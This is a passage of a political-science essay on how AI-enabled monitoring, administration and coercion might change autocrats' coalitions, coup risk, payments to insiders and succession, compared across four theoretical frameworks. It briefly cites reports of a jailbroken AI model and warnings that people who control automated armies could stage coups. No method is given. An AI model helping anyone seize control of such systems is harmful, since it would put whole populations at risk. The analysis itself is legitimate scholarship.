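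When Clarke and Stone corrected the error, 33 of the book's 70 estimates lost their statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. For example, the book had reported that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived almost 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, an estimate more than four times too high. Clarke and Stone also found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S in the book's data. The tests therefore could not separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of how replaceable supporters are, which the theory treats as distinct.

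The theory's founders accepted the statistical criticism, but reported that coalition size still predicted public and private goods in new tests. The 2022 comparison avoids part of the old problem when it covers only autocracies, because differences between democracies and dictatorships can't then explain the result. Differences in openness among autocracies still could, since the coalition measure is based on rules about elections, parties and succession.

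Some evidence suggests that coalition size also matters for how long regimes last. A V-Dem policy brief, using data going back to 1789, reports that regimes with larger support coalitions survived significantly longer, and that those with more diverse supporters lasted longer still. Regimes with narrow coalitions were more vulnerable to coups. These patterns held across different types of regime, so a regime's type can't be the whole explanation. But the brief counts all the groups that support a regime, and a popular dictator could have millions of supporters while needing only a few of them to stay in power.

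### Similar coalitions, different organisations

According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, members of a winning coalition particularly like juntas and monarchies, where the coalition and the selectorate are both small. But in the 2014 data, military regimes were much less stable than monarchies. About 13% of military regimes fell in an average year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Military rulers also lost office more often, with between 16% and 20% doing so in an average year, compared with about 5% of monarchs.

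The figures for monarchies come from only 19 regimes, of which 12 collapsed, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The incentives Geddes describes may explain it. Unlike an officer, who still has a profession after giving up power, a prince who loses the monarchy also loses his rank.

A junta and a personal dictatorship can be even more alike in W and S. Suppose the rulers of two countries each need 20 supporters from a selectorate of 200. In one country the supporters are commanders who have their own troops, meet every week and choose the president. In the other they are relatives and cronies whom the ruler appointed, and each deals with him separately. W/S is 0.1 in both countries, so in the private-goods illustration with d = 0.9, both rulers have to pay out 11% of revenue.

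If each ruler dismissed one of the 20, the commanders would notice the absence at their next meeting and could decide together how to respond. The cronies might hear of the dismissal only as a rumour, and none of them could safely ask the others what they thought. Geddes and colleagues point out that the two types of regime can have the same formal institutions and the same ratio of W to S, but the members of a military regime are better able to restrain their leader.

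Regular meetings do not always enable elites to constrain a dictator. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, Kaire (2022) argues that members of a regime can hold a great deal of power and still have little influence over the dictator, because conflicting interests prevent them from agreeing when or how to challenge him. If half of the 20 commanders hated the other half, the president could probably dismiss one without much risk. Kaire therefore measures how well elites can act together, since neither their number nor the regime's type measures this directly.

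Argentina's junta (1976–1983) and Amin's regime in Uganda (1971–1979) roughly match the invented pair. Argentina's first military president tried to back out of an agreement to rotate the office, but the senior officers kept the power to choose the president, and four generals led the country in seven years. In Uganda, nobody could make Amin step aside. Both regimes then lost a war. After their defeat in the Falklands in 1982, the Argentine officers held elections and returned to their barracks. Amin held on until Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove him out and ended his regime.

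A selectorate theorist could answer that Amin's coalition was smaller than the junta's. That may be true, but nobody has a reliable count of either, and inferring their sizes from Amin's survival would be circular.

The two approaches also differ on the effects of recessions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect an economic shock to make a mass uprising more likely but to have only a modest effect on the risk of a coup. Geddes expects bad economic news to split the officers of a military regime. Both could be right if military regimes are a minority of autocracies, because an average across all autocracies could then hide a larger effect in juntas. A fair test would have to look at juntas separately.

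Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect a ruler whose supporters think he is dying to enlarge his coalition, because the drawbacks will fall on his successor. Geddes expects a party regime to survive its ruler's death and a personalist one to collapse. These predictions are compatible, but if two dying rulers had coalitions of the same size, W and S would give no reason to expect one regime to outlast its ruler and the other to fall.

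Selectorate theory can explain some differences between regimes with equally large coalitions by how long their leaders have been in office. Melnick and colleagues found that leaders pay less for loyalty the longer they stay, so a junta that replaces its president every three years should treat its members better than a personal ruler treats his cronies in his twentieth year. But the theory takes the leader's time in office as given, so it doesn't explain why the officers can make their president leave after three years when the cronies can't remove their ruler after twenty.

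## What each framework predicts when AI replaces supporters

An autocrat could use AI in three increasingly drastic ways. With monitoring, AI watches officials, who keep their posts. With automated administration, AI also does most of the government's office work, but people still hold the weapons. With automated coercion, machines can also make arrests and put down an uprising without soldiers or police. China has tried monitoring its officials with AI, and the United Arab Emirates has begun to automate administration, but no regime has automated coercion.

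A ruler can replace workers with AI without replacing supporters. Towards the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants. Together that was about one for every 60 inhabitants, according to Page (2026) in *AI and democracy*. Page argues that AI could do the same work at a fraction of the cost. Hardly any of the informants had a say in who ruled East Germany, so replacing all 190,000 with software would have saved money but barely changed the size of the winning coalition (W).

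The table assumes a ruler who introduces all three uses of AI in turn and commands the systems himself. Most of the models predate today's AI, so the entries are inferences from their logic rather than forecasts by the scholars who built them. "Control models" here include the work on soldiers, police and disloyal officials.

| | Selectorate theory | Power-sharing models | Control models | Regime types |
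|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition size | Falls if AI replaces people whose support the ruler needs | Changes little until the ruler can govern alone, then drops suddenly | Soldiers and officials lose their places, and a few operators gain them | Shrinks to a narrow circle around the ruler |
| Payments to insiders | Low in total while the selectorate stays large | Rise while allies can still rebel, then fall | Move from soldiers to the people who run the systems | Personal favours replace careers |
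| Coups | Fewer | More during the changeover, then very few | Fewer by troops, more by people who can take over the systems | Officers give up power less willingly |
| Parties and legislatures | Survive, because they keep the selectorate large | Stop restraining the ruler, even if they survive | Matter less than the agency that runs the systems | The party loses control of appointments |
| Public goods | Fall with coalition size | No clear prediction | Fall once AI can contain protest | No clear prediction |
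| Succession | A dying ruler has to pay far more for loyalty | The heir has to build up his own power | Whoever controls the systems has the advantage | The regime may collapse with its ruler |

### Coalition size and payments

Under selectorate theory, W falls only when AI replaces someone whose support the ruler needed. AI monitoring leaves W unchanged, and automating tax audits probably does too. Automating a provincial government could reduce W if the province's party boss could have taken it over to a rival. Automating coercion could reduce W most, because rulers nearly always need the support of their military commanders.

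In power-sharing models, the outcome depends on how much power the allies have. They may all keep their posts for years while AI strengthens the ruler, then lose them together in the jump to sole rule, once he can govern alone. In the control models, soldiers and officials lose influence while the few people who operate the systems gain it. The typology doesn't measure the number of supporters, but it implies that decisions will move from the army or the party to the ruler's own circle. All four frameworks therefore predict that fewer people will have influence, so a shrinking inner circle would not show which one is right.

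They differ more about money. In selectorate theory's payment formula, a ruler with a small W/S and a discount factor (d) of 0.9 pays out about 10% of revenue. The formula doesn't include monitoring, but we can add it. Suppose AI exposes half of all defectors before the challenger wins, and those defectors get nothing. This halves the value of defecting, and when W/S is 0.01, the ruler's payments fall from 10% of revenue to 5%.

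Power-sharing models predict that payments will rise at first, because allies who can still rebel will want something in return for accepting systems that weaken them. The ruler can stop paying once they no longer threaten him. Control models predict that the money will move to whoever can now do the most damage. The typology predicts more about what insiders receive than how much. A party rewards its officials partly with careers, and if AI does the work of junior posts, there are fewer careers to offer. The ruler then has to rely more on personal favours.

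### Coups during the changeover

Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler will be safer once W has fallen, if S stays large, because each remaining supporter is easy to replace. The transition may be dangerous even under this theory. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of 100,000, but will need only 50 supporters once his machines arrive next year.

If all 1,000 supporters have the same 5% chance of keeping a place, they lose little on average, because the 50 who stay will share the money that used to go to everyone. With d at 0.9, the ruler can keep all 1,000 this year for about 11% of revenue. But if 950 of them already know that machines will replace them, they expect nothing from him after this year. Each will stay only if he matches what a challenger would pay, which raises his total to about 96% of revenue. A ruler therefore has good reason to hide which supporters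 he plans to replace. The 11% figure is probably too low for real people, who would dislike a 95% chance of dismissal even if the average payout stayed the same.

The power-sharing models predict a risk of rebellion even if every ally keeps his post. Once the ruler can govern alone, even a rebellion by all his allies would fall short of the threshold needed to succeed. Allies who expect this have a reason to rebel while they could still win.

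In the control models, the risk of a coup depends on who can give the machines orders. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, suggests that AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. It says the culprits could be people at the companies that build the machines, leaders already in office or foreign enemies, and that a cyberattack could give an attacker control of the weapons. Both predictions could come true in different regimes. Nobody else can use the machines in a coup if only the ruler can command them, but if a dozen people have access, a plotter may need to persuade only one or two of them instead of several generals and their troops.

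Geddes argues that officers often give up power peacefully because they can return to their military careers. If machines have replaced most of the troops, officers have less to return to, so her argument implies that they would try harder to stay in office, as party officials do. Automation could therefore make military rule last longer even if the officers governed no better.

### Parties, public services and heirs

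Selectorate theory predicts that an autocrat with AI will keep his mass party and rigged elections because they make his insiders easy to replace. In the power-sharing models, these institutions may also survive, but they will stop restraining the ruler once their members can't punish him. Observers could test this difference by checking whether a council can still refuse the ruler, for example by rejecting a budget or the dismissal of a minister.

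Automated administration also weakens a party's promise of promotion. In the earlier example based on Magaloni's model, an ambitious official stays loyal if he thinks his chance of a good party career is above 58%. Suppose it is 70% now. If AI lets the government abolish half the senior posts and the same number of people compete for the rest, his chance drops to 35%, and conspiring becomes the better choice. The party can avoid this by recruiting fewer young people, but that doesn't help officials who have spent ten years waiting. The typology implies a further loss, because a ruler who decides which posts to keep can use that power to take appointments away from the party. In the control models, official posts matter less than access, and the agency that runs the systems may have more influence than the whole legislature.

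Public services depend on whom the ruler needs. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), states seem to serve human interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, obey laws and carry out orders, and AI could weaken that link. Von Knebel reviews research on why elites extended the vote and finds that they needed large armies and, later, educated workers. Automation reduces both needs. Von Knebel gives less weight to fear of revolt, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. If von Knebel is right, schooling could decline when AI replaces workers, even where people can still protest. The control models predict a later decline, once AI can stop protests.

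In selectorate theory, the decline follows from a smaller W, but AI could also make public services cheaper. In the earlier $1,000 example, a coalition of 10 preferred $100 each in cash to a public good worth $20 to each person. If AI lowers the price of that good to $100, the coalition prefers the good, because keeping the cash would give each member only $10. A ruler who would never have paid for doctors might therefore keep an automated clinic open. Power-sharing and control models don't predict much here, because power-sharing models are mainly about how a ruler divides benefits among insiders, and officers or party leaders can hold any view on health care.

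AI does little to solve the problem of succession, and may make it worse. In selectorate theory, a dying ruler's supporters lose their main reason to stay loyal, however few they are. In the power-sharing models, an heir usually has to rebuild the position that an established autocrat held. Machines could change that, because an heir can inherit a robot force more easily than a reputation. But he would need the means to command it, and in the control models the people who hold those means can sell them to someone else. Personalist regimes rarely outlast their rulers, and a system that only one person can command could leave nobody in charge when he dies.

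### When the essential people are scarce

The control models predict that power will move to the people who run the AI, while selectorate theory predicts a small group of cheap, replaceable supporters. A selectorate theorist could accommodate the first prediction by treating engineers as the new winning coalition. With d = 0.9, the payment formula then gives the following amounts the ruler must pay.

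| Essential supporters (W) | People who could fill their places (S) | Share of revenue paid out | Share per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 100 | 18% | 0.36% |
| 50 | 60 | 40% | 0.8% |

Cutting the coalition from 1,000 to 50 doesn't change the total, although each supporter gets twenty times as much. The total rises to 40% when the 50 are engineers and only 60 people in the country are qualified. An engineer who defects then has a five-in-six chance of a place in the next coalition, so he has little to fear from a change of ruler.

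The last row is outside the range in which the published model uses this formula. If a challenger needed 50 of the 60 engineers, the ruler could stop him by keeping 11, which would cost less than 3% of revenue under the published rules. The 40% is correct only if the ruler falls as soon as any of his 50 engineers stops working, even if no rival has recruited 50 of his own. This could be realistic for a surveillance system that needs constant repair. But the ruler then depends on the engineers' work, as the control models describe, and not just on their refusal to back a rival.

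It is also doubtful that the 60 engineers are a selectorate. They have no special say in choosing the leader, unless being able to shut down the ruler's systems counts as one. If researchers redefine S after seeing how well the ruler pays his engineers, they can make any payment fit the theory, by saying that S was small if pay is high and large if it is low.

They could make it a prediction by first listing the people with the training and security clearance to maintain a particular system and estimating how long a replacement would take to learn the job, then forecasting what the ruler will have to pay. In the table, training and clearing another 40 engineers cuts the ruler's bill from 40% to 18%. The control models give less reason to expect a fall, because every engineer with access could still sabotage the system, and the ruler might now have to keep 100 people happy instead of 60.

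Russia's favours to IT workers after February 2022 fit both accounts. Keeping programmers in the country gave the Kremlin a supply of replacements, which is a sound strategy under selectorate theory, but it also prevented a shortage of people whose work the Kremlin needed. Pay within the few teams that maintain the security systems would be better evidence than benefits for a whole profession.

Gunitsky notes that by the second century the Praetorian Guard was auctioning off the empire. Engineers could do something similar only once coercion is automated, because the people who maintained the machines would then have access to both the ruler's information and his armed force.

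### A party state that builds AI and a personal ruler who rents it

China comes closest to being a party state that builds its own AI, although private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build its best models. The state monitors these companies. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, large platforms have had to file details of any recommendation system that can influence public opinion since March 2022, and major updates can trigger a security review. Kaire adds that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads a new commission that oversees science and technology.

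With these arrangements, a party state can manage its engineers by training many of them, which keeps each one replaceable, and by offering them careers that will outlast the current leader. The power-sharing models imply that AI's effect depends on who controls the overseers. If party bodies control them, AI strengthens the party as a whole. If the leader's personal allies do, AI increases his own share of power, and party rule can become personalist rule without any change in the party's name or size.

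A personal ruler who rents AI has fewer engineers to worry about. He can also gain power quickly, because signing a contract takes much less time than training professionals. That speed is dangerous because it leaves him little time to reassure his allies or buy them off. He can lose the power just as fast. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, recounts that the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came three days after one of them was released.

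The earlier power-sharing example, in which governing takes 0.6 of all power, shows why losing rented AI would be dangerous. Suppose the ruler has 0.4 of his own and rents systems that add 0.2. He can now govern alone, so he dismisses his allies. If the supplier then cuts him off, he is back at 0.4 without allies, and will fall in any crisis where survival takes more than that. With loyal allies, he could have survived any crisis that took up to 0.6. Renting AI is therefore much safer for a ruler who keeps his allies.

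Rented AI also does little to help an heir. A foreign company may serve whoever controls the government and pays the bill, so a successful plotter could take over the contract. The systems would then protect the office but not the person who holds it. A party state, by contrast, has an institution that can pass control from one leader to the next, at least while the party still decides who leads.

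The two regimes differ both in whether they have a party and in whether they build or rent their AI. The Emirates rent much of their AI, but they are a federation of monarchies whose ruling families can choose an heir, so they should be less fragile than a personal ruler with the same suppliers. A personal ruler with his own AI industry would still have a succession problem.

There is also some evidence that how governments use AI doesn't closely follow regime type. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, including pooled government data and users who ignored required human checks, in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. Six systems are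 a small sample, and the study covers how governments use AI, not who loses power. But it suggests that we can't tell from a label such as "party rule" how a particular AI system works or who can misuse it.

### Whether AI could make autocracies permanent

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI-enabled autocracies could be extremely difficult to overthrow. He argues that the people who carry out an autocrat's orders often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be, and that machines would have no such limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, much as Forethought does, that AI could end a dictator's need for a coalition. W would then fall towards zero, and selectorate theory predicts little about a ruler who needs no supporters.

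In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex put Amodei's warning to Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two scholars of Chinese censorship, and both doubted that AI necessarily favours the government. Roberts accepts that machine surveillance would reduce a ruler's dependence on watchers with interests of their own, but she expects citizens and the government to keep adapting to each other. Pan points out that China had mass surveillance before generative AI. Its officials already accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real opponent, so AI may help them less than outsiders assume.

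But Roberts also argues that more accurate surveillance would punish fewer innocent people, and so might provoke less anger. As AI improves, today's error rates could therefore become a weaker reason to doubt that a dictatorship can be permanent.

Citizens can use AI too. Roberts suggests that it could do some of the work of the civic organisations China has suppressed, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. Joshi and Feldstein argue that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. Page describes a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. But Brazil has courts and competitive elections, and a Chinese user with the same evidence may have nobody to take it to. Exposure would hurt an autocrat most if he pays his supporters through corruption and his opponents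 can still organise.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that much of AI's power over citizens comes from bluff. People obey because the system might be watching, and when it fails in public, their fear can quickly turn to anger. The paper calls a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", but a dictatorship can last a very long time without one. The argument is also mostly about citizens, while most rulers who lose power by force lose it to insiders. A ruler could stay in power for decades despite restless citizens if no general or minister could act against him.

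*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a government can't imprison an AI agent or put it on trial, and so the agent has no real loyalty. This is only partly convincing. Rulers threaten people with prison because people have interests that conflict with the ruler's, and the threat would be unnecessary for a machine with no such interests. But if someone has tampered with the machine or its training has gone wrong, punishment can't fix it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* also expects automation to create many unemployed and disaffected citizens. They are a larger danger to a ruler who has automated administration than to one who has automated coercion, because human police may sympathise with them.

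*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression makes him safer for now but raises what he stands to lose if he ever falls. With more at stake, he values loyalty over competence, so he gets worse advice and makes bigger mistakes. Cheap AI repression could start this cycle sooner. An able AI adviser might interrupt it, because the ruler could get good advice without trusting an able person, but he would have to accept advice he didn't like, such as a warning that his war would fail.

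None of these works compares the frameworks systematically. Félix, Duarte and colleagues write in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that a comprehensive theory of AI and autocratic survival is still missing. They also object that most models of autocracy leave out how little dictators, their supporters and their opponents know. This omission matters particularly for AI, because in most of the models here the players know each other's strength or misjudge it only slightly, but nobody knows how well a robot police force would perform against its first uprising.

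### Observations that would tell the frameworks apart

Evidence would favor selectorate theory if a ruler automated his army, needed fewer supporters, and then paid out the same or a smaller share of revenue while those supporters stayed loyal. The theory also predicts that public services in that regime would get worse unless AI had made them cheaper. Evidence would count against the theory if a small inner circle took a growing share of revenue even though many people were qualified to replace its members. Researchers would have to count these potential replacements beforehand.

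Timing is the best test of power-sharing models. If they are right, coups and purges should cluster in the months before an AI system can replace the power of the ruler's allies, for example after he announces that he will move armed units to a central AI command. Once the system works, coups should become rare and councils should stop refusing the ruler anything important.

Researchers who studied only the first few years could easily conclude that AI makes rulers less safe, even if it makes them safer in the long run. Suppose a ruler normally faces a 4% risk of a coup each year. AI raises the risk to 10% for the five years of the changeover, then lowers it to 1%. After five years, 59% of the rulers with AI have escaped a coup, compared with 82% of those without. After twenty years, the figures are 51% and 44%.

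Rulers may also automate because they already fear a coup, in which case AI would appear to cause coups that would have happened anyway. If a foreign government delays some regimes' automation by blocking a supplier for reasons unrelated to their domestic politics, researchers can compare those regimes with similar ones that kept access to help determine whether AI itself contributes to coups.

The control models predict that budgets, legal immunity and promotions will go to whoever operates the AI systems, and that rulers will start splitting technical teams as they once split their guards. A failed plot that began with a delayed alert or a stolen password would be stronger evidence for these models than either of those patterns. The officials who got Zero Trust rolled back fit the models, because their control over local government protected them regardless of what the software could detect.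 The Iranian regime's survival in January 2026 also fits, because it depended on armed men doing work that cameras could not. But neither case tests what happens after machines replace armed men.

To test the typology, researchers could compare party and personalist regimes that have similar AI and similar numbers of insiders. If the party regimes survive their leaders' deaths and the personalist ones collapse, organisation matters in a way that W and S don't capture. The difference in how long the two types have lasted in the past would be a useful baseline, though richer party states may also have better AI. If AI lets personalist rulers pass power smoothly to an heir, one of the typology's most reliable predictions will have failed.
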